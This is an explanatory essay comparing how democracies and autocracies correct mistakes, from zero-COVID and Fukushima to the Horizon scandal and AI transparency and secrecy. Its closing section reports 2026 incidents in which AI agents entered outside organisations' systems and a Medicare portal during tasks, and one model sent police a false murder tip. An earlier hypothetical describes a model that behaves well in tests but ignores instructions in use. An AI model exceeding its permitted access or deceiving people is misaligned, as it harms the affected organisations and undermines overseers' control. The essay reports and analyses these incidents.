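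Once the leaders decided to act, they moved quickly. They sealed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million people, on 23 January, and builders finished a new hospital there in about ten days. By 19 March the country had reported a day without new local infections. The party replaced its chiefs in Hubei and Wuhan, and the police withdrew Li's reprimand after he had died of COVID-19. By the end of 2021, mainland China had recorded fewer than 5,000 deaths and the United States more than 800,000. China missed some deaths, but undercounting can't explain most of that difference.

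The strategy of stamping out every outbreak, known as zero-COVID, therefore succeeded at first. It became a mistake as vaccines became available and more contagious variants made outbreaks harder to stop. In spring 2022 the authorities confined most of Shanghai's 25 million people to their homes for about two months, and many struggled to get food. Millions of people could see the problem, and many posted about it. But by then the policy was closely associated with Xi, and in May the party's top committee ordered officials to fight any speech that questioned it. When the head of the World Health Organization called the strategy unsustainable that month, censors removed his remarks from Chinese social media.

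The government began to loosen the rules in November. Later that month, a fire in an apartment block in Urumqi killed ten people, and many suspected that lockdown barriers had trapped the victims. Protests followed in several cities, and on 7 December the government abandoned most of the policy. The protests may have hastened the decision, but infections were already at record levels and the economy was suffering, so it is hard to say how much the protests mattered.

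China reversed the policy at the start of winter, when about a third of people over 80 had not completed a basic course of vaccination. The government reported about 60,000 deaths in hospital over the first five weeks, while outside estimates for the whole wave generally run from one to two million deaths. New Zealand had also tried to eliminate the virus, but its government announced in October 2021 that it would move away from that strategy, and it eased restrictions in stages as vaccination rose. New Zealand is small and had more effective vaccines, so politics cannot explain the whole difference. Still, Chinese health officials were not allowed to question the policy, so they could hardly prepare people for its end.

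### Which mistakes reach the top?

The Chinese evidence suggests that whether a mistake gets corrected depends more on who made it than on how large it is. Autocrats are fairly good at correcting errors when they can blame someone below them and when the correction strengthens their own position. Technical faults, corruption and failed policies in a single province often fit this description. The top leaders' own errors are the hardest to correct, because the people who would have to approve the correction are the ones it would embarrass.

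Many AI failures would fall into the easier group. If one city's hospitals bought a system that ranked emergency patients badly, the central government could punish the officials responsible and order every hospital to stop using it. The government might well act faster than a democracy in which the supplier could challenge the order in court.

Suppose that the leader has publicly staked his country's future on one national AI system and promotes officials who adopt it fastest. Engineers discover that it behaves well in tests but sometimes ignores its instructions in ordinary use. Their director expects a promotion when the system launches, so he may keep the fault out of his report. Officials who run trials have reason to choose easy tasks and to assign their best staff to watch for errors. Outside researchers who might have criticised the results never see them. Even if the leader hears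 about the fault, he has to admit a mistake before anyone can act, and by then factories and ministries may depend on the system.

In 2017 China set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. A leader can pursue that goal without vouching for any particular AI system, so the programme is not in the same position as zero-COVID was in 2022. How freely engineers can report a fault in a system will depend partly on whether the leader has vouched for it.

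A serious objection to this comparison is that zero-COVID mainly hurt ordinary people, whereas an AI system that ignored its instructions could threaten the leader's own control. Autocrats watch closely for threats to their power, so a leader might take this fault more seriously than a failing health policy, and might even reward engineers for finding it. But Ceaușescu also had a strong motive to listen, and the people around him still did not tell him how unpopular he was.

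## Why do democracies leave some known mistakes uncorrected?

In a democracy, a mistake can go uncorrected for years after someone reports it, whereas people in a dictatorship are often afraid to report mistakes. Thirteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, an engineer warned his company about the danger that led to it, and he had no reason to fear prison for doing so. Other democracies have left known mistakes uncorrected for much longer. The reasons vary, and a freer press would have removed only some of them.

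### Secrecy: the Windscale fire

On 10 October 1957, workers at Windscale in north-west England found a fire in one of the two reactors that made plutonium for Britain's bombs. Two days later, tests found radioactive iodine in local milk. No official limit existed, so the site's health physicists agreed on one, and some samples contained eight times that amount. That night, police officers and milk board staff woke farmers to stop them from sending out their milk. The ban soon covered about 600 farms, though the authorities explained little until they held local meetings on 16 October (Batten, 2011, *A Significant Moment in the Development of Nuclear Liability and Compensation*).

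This was much better than the Soviet response in 1986, when officials in Belorussia stopped people from warning each other about milk. The British government was more secretive about the cause. Sir William Penney, who had led the development of Britain's atomic bomb, chaired an inquiry that reported within about two weeks. The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told Parliament on 8 November that he wanted to give "the fullest possible information" (Hansard, 1957). He then published what he called a "less technical version", and Penney's own report stayed secret until 1988.

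Macmillan was negotiating with the United States to restore nuclear cooperation. He feared that the failings described in the full report would endanger those talks, according to Richard Wakeford, whose journal later printed it (quoted in Davies, 2017, *Journal marks 60th anniversary of the first serious nuclear accidents*). The Americans agreed to cooperate the following year. According to Learning on Screen's *Windscale accident papers released* (1988), papers released that year showed a second motive: officials had warned that the full report would damage public confidence in the nuclear industry.

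It is hard to say how much damage the secrecy did. Britain never restarted either of the dangerous reactors, so they were out of use long before the public could read the report. An energy minister told MPs in 1988 that everything in the new papers about the causes and effects of the fire was already public (Hansard, 1988). But he was describing what people knew by 1988. Voters in 1957 could not properly judge how the Atomic Energy Authority had managed Windscale, and the Authority went on running other reactors.

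When an opposition MP asked Macmillan for a completely independent committee, he replied that all the real experts worked, in one way or another, for the Authority. Batten adds that this monopoly hurt farmers who wanted compensation for more than lost milk, because a physicist who testified for them would have risked his career. Expertise in advanced AI is similarly concentrated, with much of it in the companies that build the technology. Governments also treat AI as a matter of national rivalry, so a minister may have Macmillan's reason to hide a failure. The race with autocracies leads people to make the error-correction argument, but it could also make democracies less open.

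### Captured regulators: Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, a tsunami flooded the emergency generators at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. About 150,000 people had to leave their homes. Japan's parliament set up the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission, which spent more than 900 hours questioning 1,167 people. Its 2012 report concluded that the disaster was "manmade", because the plant's owner, TEPCO, and its regulators could have foreseen and prevented it.

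TEPCO, the operator of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and its regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all the plant's electricity. The main regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), knew that TEPCO had done nothing to reduce this risk but gave it no specific instructions. NISA told nuclear operators that they didn't need to consider a total loss of power because it was unlikely, then asked them to write the justification for that decision.

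The commission called this "regulatory capture", meaning that the regulator had come to serve the industry it was supposed to oversee. NISA belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and it lacked the expertise to challenge TEPCO. The company opposed new rules because they might interrupt operations at its plants or weaken its position in lawsuits.

Neither a scandal nor a change of government had ended this arrangement. In 2002 TEPCO admitted falsifying safety records and its president resigned, but NISA stayed in charge of regulating the company. In 2009 voters replaced the party that had governed Japan for most of the previous half-century. The new government also favoured nuclear power and planned to get about half the country's electricity from it by 2030.

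The commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, blamed Japanese culture, including "our reflexive obedience". His explanation is not very convincing, because American regulators had neglected similar warnings before Three Mile Island. The ministry's conflict of interest and TEPCO's fear of expensive rules explain more and could arise in any country.

The inquiry is good evidence for democracy. When NISA failed to answer several requests for information, the commission used parliament's powers to obtain the information. It thought much of the collusion might otherwise have stayed hidden. In June 2012, parliament voted to replace both nuclear regulators, according to Eco-Business' *Fukushima disaster was man-made, investigation finds*. But it took a disaster to bring about the inquiry and the new regulator.

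A government that regulates AI and also wants its country to lead in AI has the same conflict of interest as Japan's ministry. Its regulator may depend on the developers' engineers to explain what a system can do. If serious accidents are rare, ignoring the risk will look sensible until one happens.

### Trusting the computer: Horizon

In 1999, the state-owned British Post Office began installing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches, had to make up any missing money. Faults in Horizon made money appear to be missing when it was not. Alan Bates, who ran a branch in Wales, queried an unexplained shortfall in 2000 and lost his contract in 2003.

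The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* reports that about 1,000 subpostmasters were wrongfully prosecuted. More than 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal, according to the BBC's *Post Office scandal had 'disastrous' impact on victims*.

Each subpostmaster could see only one branch's accounts. A single shortfall might come from theft, carelessness or a fault in the Horizon software, and only the Post Office and Fujitsu, which supplied the software, could compare it with hundreds of others. The Post Office was also the supposed victim, the investigator and often the prosecutor. Courts in England and Wales presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not, and defendants struggled to get the records that might have provided that evidence. Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had “disastrous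 impact on victims* quotes the finding of Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the public inquiry, that senior staff "knew or at the least should have known" that Horizon could make errors.

The magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009, but prosecutions continued for several more years. In December 2019, after 555 people had sued, the High Court ruled that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. The Post Office settled the case for £57.75 million, most of which went on legal costs. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021. Parliament cleared hundreds more people in May 2024, four months after a television drama had made the case famous.

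Compensation took even longer. The government had paid about £1 billion by June 2025, but the following month Williams was still asking it and the Post Office to agree on what "full and fair" compensation meant. This was one of 19 recommendations in the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Chair calls for swift action to deliver full and fair compensation* (2025).

AI could make this kind of injustice harder to prove. Horizon was ordinary software, and experts eventually identified particular bugs and showed how they affected a branch's accounts. A modern AI system produces its decisions from billions of numbers that no programmer wrote, so someone wrongly accused because of its output may have no specific fault to point to.

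### Slow harm: leaded petrol

The danger of leaded petrol was public almost from the start. American companies began selling it in 1923 because a little lead made engines run more smoothly. The next year, five workers died of lead poisoning at a New Jersey refinery, and newspapers covered the deaths widely. In 1925 the physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that the public would be poisoned so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the government recognised the danger. A government committee found no good grounds for a ban but asked for more research, most of which the lead and motor industries paid for over about 40 years.

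The US government began reducing lead in petrol in the 1970s, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed to meet other pollution rules. Average lead levels in Americans' blood fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980. The final ban for road vehicles took effect in 1996, 71 years after Henderson's prediction. By then, several generations had breathed in lead as children, when even small amounts can lower intelligence.

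Parents could not tell whether leaded petrol was the reason their child struggled at school. Like chronic hunger, the harm changed too little from day to day to make news, while drivers noticed the fuel's benefit at once. China stopped selling leaded petrol in 2000, the same year as Britain. China had far fewer cars and could rely on research that scientists in democracies had already published, so the date is weak evidence for autocracy. But it suggests that elections did not make Britain act especially fast.

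Slow harms from AI, such as doctors losing skills, would be especially hard to trace if AI companies held most of the data and paid for most of the studies, as the lead industry did.

### What voters reward and punish

Politicians may also neglect a known danger because preventing it wins few votes. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) examines how the vote for the president's party varied with federal spending on disasters in the three years before each election. It covers 3,141 American counties and the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, and controls for permanent differences between counties and for national swings.

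Raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the president's party in that county. Across the country, that works out at one extra vote for roughly every $27,000. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences, had no detectable effect on votes. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of it prevented about $7.37 of damage in a single four-year election cycle. To count the benefits in later cycles, they allowed for 17% interest and 26% depreciation per cycle:

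7.37 / (1.17 × 1.26 − 1) ≈ 15.5

"Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy" estimates that each dollar spent on disaster preparedness prevents about $15 in future damage. This is an average, and the next project would probably be worth less if governments had already built the most useful ones. Even so, the US federal government spent $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief between 1985 and 2004 and only $195 million a year on preparedness.

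Voters rewarded relief that went directly to individuals but not collective relief such as clearing debris, so they may have been responding more to the money than to competent government. But voters will sometimes pay for prevention. In 2006, after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 64% of California's voters approved $4.1 billion for flood control, and many of them lived far from most of the planned work.

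Sarah Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022) disagree that voters care less about disaster preparedness than about relief. Their research, summarised in the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, suggests that legislators underestimate public support for preparedness. Voters could want preparedness yet seem to care less about it if they rarely know which politician paid for it. AI safety testing has the same problem, so governments may underfund it even where most voters want it.

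Voters could also weaken correction by punishing governments for events they did not cause. Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argued in 2004 that voters regularly do this after droughts, floods and shark attacks (abstract in Marginal Revolution, *Blind Retrospection Electoral Responses To Drought, Flu, and Shark Attacks*, 2012). In their most famous case, sharks killed four people in New Jersey in July 1916, and President Woodrow Wilson ran for re-election that November. Achen and Bartels estimated that the attacks reduced his vote by more than three percentage points in the affected counties (Salon, 2022) and by about ten points in beach communities (Bunk).

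Fowler and Hall (2016), in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections*, compared every fatal shark attack in American history with county election results from 1872 to 2012 and found no systematic effect. The 1916 New Jersey result shrank when they changed the statistical method and corrected errors about town boundaries. They also ran the same test on elections without shark attacks. According to Good Authority's *Do shark attacks influence elections*, an effect as large as the 1916 one appeared about 32% of the time, whereas the original analysis had implied about 1%.

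Achen and Bartels (2018) replied that they had never claimed that shark attacks generally influence presidential elections. This fairly answers the long historical survey, since few of the other attacks can have caused as much alarm as those of 1916. But it does not explain why similar swings were so common without shark attacks, so the 1916 case is weak evidence that voters punish incumbents for bad luck. Floods and droughts test this claim better, but Healy and Malhotra found no clear effect of disaster damage itself on the president's vote. The evidence that voters undervalue prevention is therefore stronger than the evidence that they punish bad luck.

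### Runciman's confidence trap

The political theorist David Runciman thinks democracies can also become careless because they are good at recovering. In *The Confidence Trap* (2013), he examines seven crises between 1918 and 2008, including the Depression and the Cuban missile crisis. The established democracies muddled through, and Runciman argues that they came to assume they always would. They therefore put off hard decisions and let the next danger grow. They also find it hard to recognise a real emergency, because their politics is full of alarm even in quiet times. Tocqueville thought Americans could safely make mistakes because they could repair them, but Runciman worries that people who rely on this may eventually make a mistake they cannot repair.

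His argument is difficult to test, because seven crises that democracies survived cannot show how often complacency is fatal. Surviving a crisis can also make people more careful, as American utilities were after Three Mile Island. Complacency is not unique to democracies either, since Soviet nuclear officials dismissed the same accident. With AI, the trap would be most dangerous if early failures did little damage, because people might believe the safeguards had worked when only luck had prevented worse harm.

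### How long did correction take?

Defenders of democracy can reply that these errors did eventually come out. A parliamentary inquiry exposed the collusion behind Fukushima, journalists and a court vindicated the subpostmasters, and independent scientists showed the harm lead was doing. The strength of this reply depends on how long the errors took to come out and what happened in the meantime.

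| Case | First clear warning or finding | Public exposure | Main correction | Harm in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windscale | 1957, Penney's report | 1988 | 1957, both reactors closed | Voters could not judge the Authority's management |
| Fukushima | 2006 | 2011–12 | 2012, new regulator | Three meltdowns and the evacuation of about 150,000 people |
| Horizon | 2000 | 2009 | 2019–24, court rulings and a law | About 1,000 wrongful prosecutions, most of them before 2009 |
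| Leaded petrol in the United States | 1925 | 1925 | 1970s to 1996 | Lead exposure in several generations of children |

Earlier exposure would probably have helped most at Fukushima and in Horizon's first nine years. It would have made less difference to leaded petrol, which newspapers had covered from the start. The subpostmasters waited ten years for the High Court's ruling after Computer Weekly told their stories. The defenders' reply mostly concerns disclosure, but much of the delay came afterwards, when people with authority did not act.

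Autocracies may still do worse. In September 1957, less than two weeks before the Windscale fire, a tank of radioactive waste exploded near Kyshtym in the Soviet Union, and about 10,000 people had to leave the area. The Soviet government did not officially acknowledge the accident until 1989. Britain did not release Penney's report until 1988, but the British public knew about the Windscale fire and the milk ban within days.

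The reply also covers only the errors that people have discovered. In March 2026, the Mirror newspaper revealed a secret review of fallout from Britain's hydrogen bomb tests in the Pacific in 1957–58. Whistleblowers at the Atomic Weapons Establishment had compiled it in 2014 from the original records, according to Military History Matters' *New evidence comes to light for Britain’s nuclear test veterans* (2026). For decades, veterans had said that it rained on the island of Kiritimati while they were there, and rain can bring fallout to the ground. Courts and pension tribunals repeatedly dismissed their testimony. Most of the veterans died before the review became public, according to University of South Wales' *What secret report reveals about British nuclear weapons tests* (2026).

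## Is AI research more open to criticism in democracies?

The subpostmasters were free to say that Horizon was faulty, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records that could prove it. People who suspect a fault in a closed AI system are in a similar position. In late 2026 the leading Chinese developers publish more of their technology than the leading American companies, although Chinese citizens are far less free to criticise their government. AI therefore doesn't fit well with the expectation that open science and open politics go together.

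### What outsiders need

A paper that explains how a company trained its model lets other researchers check the company's reasoning and try the method themselves. The paper is more useful if it also reports methods that failed. In its January 2025 paper on R1, a model that works through a problem before answering, the Chinese company DeepSeek described two approaches that had not worked.

Researchers who have a model's weights can run it on their own computers, examine the calculations inside it and repeat a test on the same model a year later. With a closed model, they can only send questions to the company's service. The company may change the model at any time, so a failure that a critic reports in March may be impossible to reproduce in June.

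A model's weights do not show what it was trained on, and some errors are hard to find without knowing that. Suppose a model scores 90% on a medical exam, but half the questions were in its training data and it had memorised the answers. It got only 80% of the other questions right, and an outsider without the training records would have trouble finding this out. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) examined 13 companies and found that none adequately disclosed overlap between training data and test questions.

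Testers of closed models also need enough access to run thousands of trials, and a promise that the company will not sue or ban them for provoking bad behaviour. Finally, they need to be free to publish bad results, which a contract or a government can prevent.

What outsiders need to check a claim depends on the claim. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks that its researchers had found using AI. One was on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and the other was on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that the HAWK attack is easy to check because it runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme. Anthropic can share the code, and anyone can see whether it recovers the secret keys. The AES attack only speeds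 up a calculation that remains impractical, so nobody can confirm it just by running it. A computer-checked proof would help, but human experts would still have to check that it proved the right statement.

### Closed American models and open Chinese ones

According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the world's four highest-ranked models on 1 September 2026 were closed, and the next four had open weights. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open software, estimates that open models are about four months behind closed ones. The best open models are Chinese. None of the 16 notable open releases Mozilla examined came with a full account of its training data. However, a public consortium in Switzerland released its model's data and training code as well as its weights, so a democracy can produce fully open AI, though not yet at the frontier.

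Chinese companies probably release weights mainly for commercial reasons. A company whose model is slightly behind the best can win users by giving it away, and foreigners who would not send their data to a Chinese server can run the model themselves. The leading American companies make their money by charging for access.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives a broader comparison. Wan and colleagues asked 100 questions about each company and awarded a point for each adequate disclosure. Thirty-four questions covered the resources used to build the model, such as data and computing power, 30 covered the model itself, and the other 36 covered how people get and use it.

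In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's three editions, while two other American companies, xAI and the image-generator developer Midjourney, each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta averaged just under 40. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba scored 32 and 26, even though both release their models' weights. The French company Mistral scored lower than either.

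American companies differ from one another in transparency much more than the typical American company differs from the Chinese ones. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it. American companies scored higher on average than foreign ones, mostly because they disclosed more about what happens after release, including usage and accountability. But Google and OpenAI scored zero on basic information about their models, such as size and design.

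Seven companies wrote their own reports for the index, and these companies tended to score higher. The researchers had to compile the reports for Anthropic and both Chinese companies from public information. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but the researchers had also made several questions harder, so growing secrecy explains only part of the fall. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists the models assessed, which include DeepSeek-R1, Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3. The developers of all three have since released newer models.

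### What Chinese models may not say

Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required AI services for the public to uphold "core socialist values" and not to produce content that undermines state power. A 2024 technical standard describes how companies are supposed to test for this. They must keep a bank of questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. They must also keep a bank of acceptable questions, including some about China's political system and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those. A company therefore can't comply by making its model refuse every question about politics.

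The political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and foreign models. The Chinese models refused more often, and their answers tended to be shorter and less accurate. Inaccurate answers hinder error correction more than refusals do, because a user can see a refusal but may believe a false answer.

Censorship may also cause technical faults. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that about 19% of the programs it asked DeepSeek-R1 to write had serious security flaws when the request mentioned nothing political. The figure rose to about 27% when the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike, which sells protection against such flaws, could not establish the cause, but it suspected an unintended effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules.

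CrowdStrike could run this test on the model itself because DeepSeek had released the weights. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity retrained R1 to answer questions that the original avoided. Foreigners can therefore find and remove censorship in an open Chinese model, but companies that offer the model to the Chinese public must leave the censorship in place.

American companies also train their models to refuse some requests, and the US government has tried to influence what models say. In July 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only models that met his administration's standard of ideological neutrality. The order puts pressure on companies that want government contracts, but they can still sell the public a model that criticises the president.

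Chinese scientists also face limits when a finding could embarrass the state. In 2020, Chinese universities told their researchers that papers on the origin of COVID-19 needed central government approval. Chinese scientists often publish work on how AI models fail, including Chinese models, but most of it threatens nobody in power. It may be unsafe to publish a paper showing that the police use a model to lock up innocent people, even though a paper on the same model's arithmetic mistakes would be safe.

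American researchers can publish either paper. They are also free to criticise a powerful company, but many depend on AI companies for jobs, funding or computing time, much as scientists who studied leaded petrol depended on the lead industry.

### Secrecy inside democracies

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it did not disclose the model's size or how it had built the training data, citing both competition and safety. Outsiders can't easily tell which reason matters more. Harold Macmillan had similarly mixed motives when he withheld the full report on the Windscale fire.

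Companies also limit who can use their strongest models. In September 2026 OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity skill and that at first only trusted testers would get its most powerful cyber abilities (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)). This keeps the abilities from criminals, but it also lets the company choose who can test and criticize them.

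The largest dispute so far concerns cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers and private messages secret. Anthropic could safely publish its July attacks because they affected no system in use. In a joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the government and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand quantum computers. Outside cryptographers can't fully check those assurances without seeing the methods.

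Two unnamed sources told Reuters that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the request of the US National Security Agency (NSA), according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The companies themselves did not mention a pause. The sources said the NSA was also considering security clearances for people who do such work, and a right to see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions about code-breaking.

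In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) is less sure that every company paused. He also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He approves of this, though he compares it to "a secret regulatory regime". Such a regime may well catch dangerous faults, but if the NSA wrongly blocks a safe model or lets a dangerous one through, hardly anyone outside will be able to object.

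The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it breaks other countries' codes as well as protecting American ones. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers showed that a random-number generator in a US government standard could contain a back door. Whoever had chosen certain constants in it might be able to predict its output and so read the messages it protected. The NSA had promoted the generator. Documents leaked in 2013 strengthened the suspicion of a back door, and the government withdrew the generator the next year. Independent cryptographers could warn of the possible back door because they were free to study the standard and publish what they found, though the generator still wasn't withdrawn until seven years after the warning.

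China already requires something like the first look that the NSA reportedly wants. Since 2021, companies there have had to report security flaws in their products to the government within two days, and the rules also restrict what researchers may publish or send abroad. Later that year, an engineer at Alibaba found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program that much of the world's software uses, and told the volunteers who maintained it. The ministry in charge suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud division for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well.

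In the United States, the companies and the government kept the problem secret for months, having discussed it privately since the summer. Once reporters learned of the pause, experts openly criticized it. The cybersecurity expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and that the effort would fail because foreign AI companies could do the same research.

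### When openness helps attackers

The NSA has a strong reason for caution. When researchers find an ordinary software flaw, they usually tell the maker privately, allow perhaps 90 days for a repair and then publish. A flaw in a cipher's mathematics is much harder to repair, because everyone who uses the cipher has to replace it. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, and many hospitals and local governments will take longer. Spies can also record encrypted messages now and read them once they learn how to break the cipher, and replacing the cipher later would not protect those messages.

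Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts much of this (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She supports careful disclosure and closer cooperation with security agencies, but she distinguishes caution in publishing a discovery from slowing discovery itself. People trust a cipher because experts have tried for years to break it and failed, so pausing those attempts leaves defenders knowing less. She also argues that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the subject because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on that interest.

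The joint statement supports her second point, since two companies separately found weaknesses within a short time. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If so, a long pause could use up most of the time American researchers have to warn people before others find the same weaknesses. This calculation is very rough, though, because a lead in general ability may not be a lead in cryptography.

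Governments can also warn people without publishing an attack. On 2 December the NSA and American technology companies announced that some important cryptography was weaker than people had believed, and Google and Mozilla sped up their move to newer methods. People with authority could act because they knew a problem existed. But outsiders could not test whether the official advice went far enough, so criticism that might have improved it had to wait.

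Releasing a model's weights involves a similar trade-off. Perplexity was able to remove political censorship from R1 by retraining it, but other people can use the same technique to remove a model's refusal to help with a cyberattack. Since the developer can't recall the weights, a sensible policy might be to release weaker models freely and keep the most dangerous ones closed until defences improve. But open models are only about four months behind closed ones, so defenders would have to work quickly.

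### What still separates the two systems

A scientist in Sweden can now examine a leading Chinese model more thoroughly than a leading American one. This partly reverses the situation after Chernobyl, when foreign experts had to work out what the Soviet delegation had left out. China can therefore benefit from criticism that its own citizens could not safely publish, if its officials read it and are willing to act on it.

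Suppose Chinese courts use an open model to recommend prison sentences, and foreign researchers show that it treats one ethnic minority more harshly. The researchers can publish their evidence, but a Chinese lawyer who repeats it in public may be punished, and the judges may never hear it. If an American court used a closed model with the same fault, researchers might take longer to find it. But defendants could still tell reporters that something was wrong, and their lawyers could ask a judge to order the company to hand over its records, though the company might object that they are trade secrets.

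The democratic advantage in AI comes more from the freedom to use findings against people in power than from open laboratories. DeepSeek and Alibaba could stop releasing weights if secrecy became more profitable or their government told them to. American companies already keep their best weights private, so democratic criticism depends heavily on whether courts, legislatures and regulators can make them disclose what outsiders cannot discover on their own.

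## Does democratic correction reach private AI companies?

Voters cannot dismiss the directors of a private company as they can dismiss a government. Shareholders usually choose those directors, though at some AI companies a foundation or a trust has a say. Democratic correction therefore has to work indirectly on frontier AI companies, the private developers of the most capable models. Outsiders can embarrass, sue or regulate these companies, or stop buying from them.

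The companies also tend to learn of their mistakes first. People notice straight away when their welfare payments stop, but when an AI agent misbehaves during a test, the only evidence may be a record on the developer's computers, and nobody outside has a reason to ask for it. Babcock & Wilcox was in much the same position when it kept quiet about its stuck valves before Three Mile Island. In 2026 the public found out how two AI companies handle such knowledge, after the companies' agents got into other organisations' computer systems or interfered with their websites.

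### Who knew, and when

| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | When the developer found it | When the developer told those affected | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Claude model, made by Anthropic, entered outside systems during a cybersecurity test | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| Claude models entered three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests | From April | 23–24 July | 27 July, but one organisation was hard to reach | 30 July |
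| An OpenAI agent entered an Australian Medicare data portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| OpenAI agents entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | From 10 July | 19–20 July | By 21 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| A Claude model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder | 18 July | By 7 October | 7 October | 9 October |

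Hugging Face is the only victim in the table known to have noticed before the developer told it. It went public three days before OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In late May, an OpenAI team had seen agents getting unauthorised internet access, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how much this mattered. The access seen in May was a precursor, an earlier and smaller failure that reveals the fault behind a later accident.

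OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three incidents within two days. The two organisations Anthropic could reach had noticed nothing. In August, while collecting records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found test runs that its search had missed, including the January incident. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

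Anthropic also corrected its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models' instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access. On 9 September it withdrew much of this, saying it now thought the models had discounted strong evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. The revision took 41 days, whereas the IAEA's advisers took six years to revise their account of Chernobyl. Anthropic had an easier job, since it held all the records and no foreign government was hiding anything from it.

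This sequence is close to what Popper would have hoped for. One organisation's openness led another to examine its own work, and preparing for an outside reviewer exposed a gap in the search. But each stage depended on a company choosing to look and then to publish.

### Ninety-seven days in Australia

The Medicare breach took much longer to come out. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending, and early on 19 June the agent got into the portal and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review covering billions of runs. On 10 September, OpenAI wrote to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public.

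The agency's staff did not see the email until the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard nothing for nine days. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). He said disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

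Of the 97 days between the breach and the first news reports, OpenAI took up to 54 to find the incident and at least 29 more to report it. The Australian government was responsible for the last 14. Parliament could expose the government's part of the delay because a senator asked for its correspondence and a minister had to produce it. The tabled messages could not reveal OpenAI's internal discussions during the four weeks before it reported the incident.

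OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records, so the delay probably did little harm. The Philadelphia tip also did little harm. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police website filed it as spam and it never reached the police. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reported that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic contacted them 81 days later, and that they criticised the delay.

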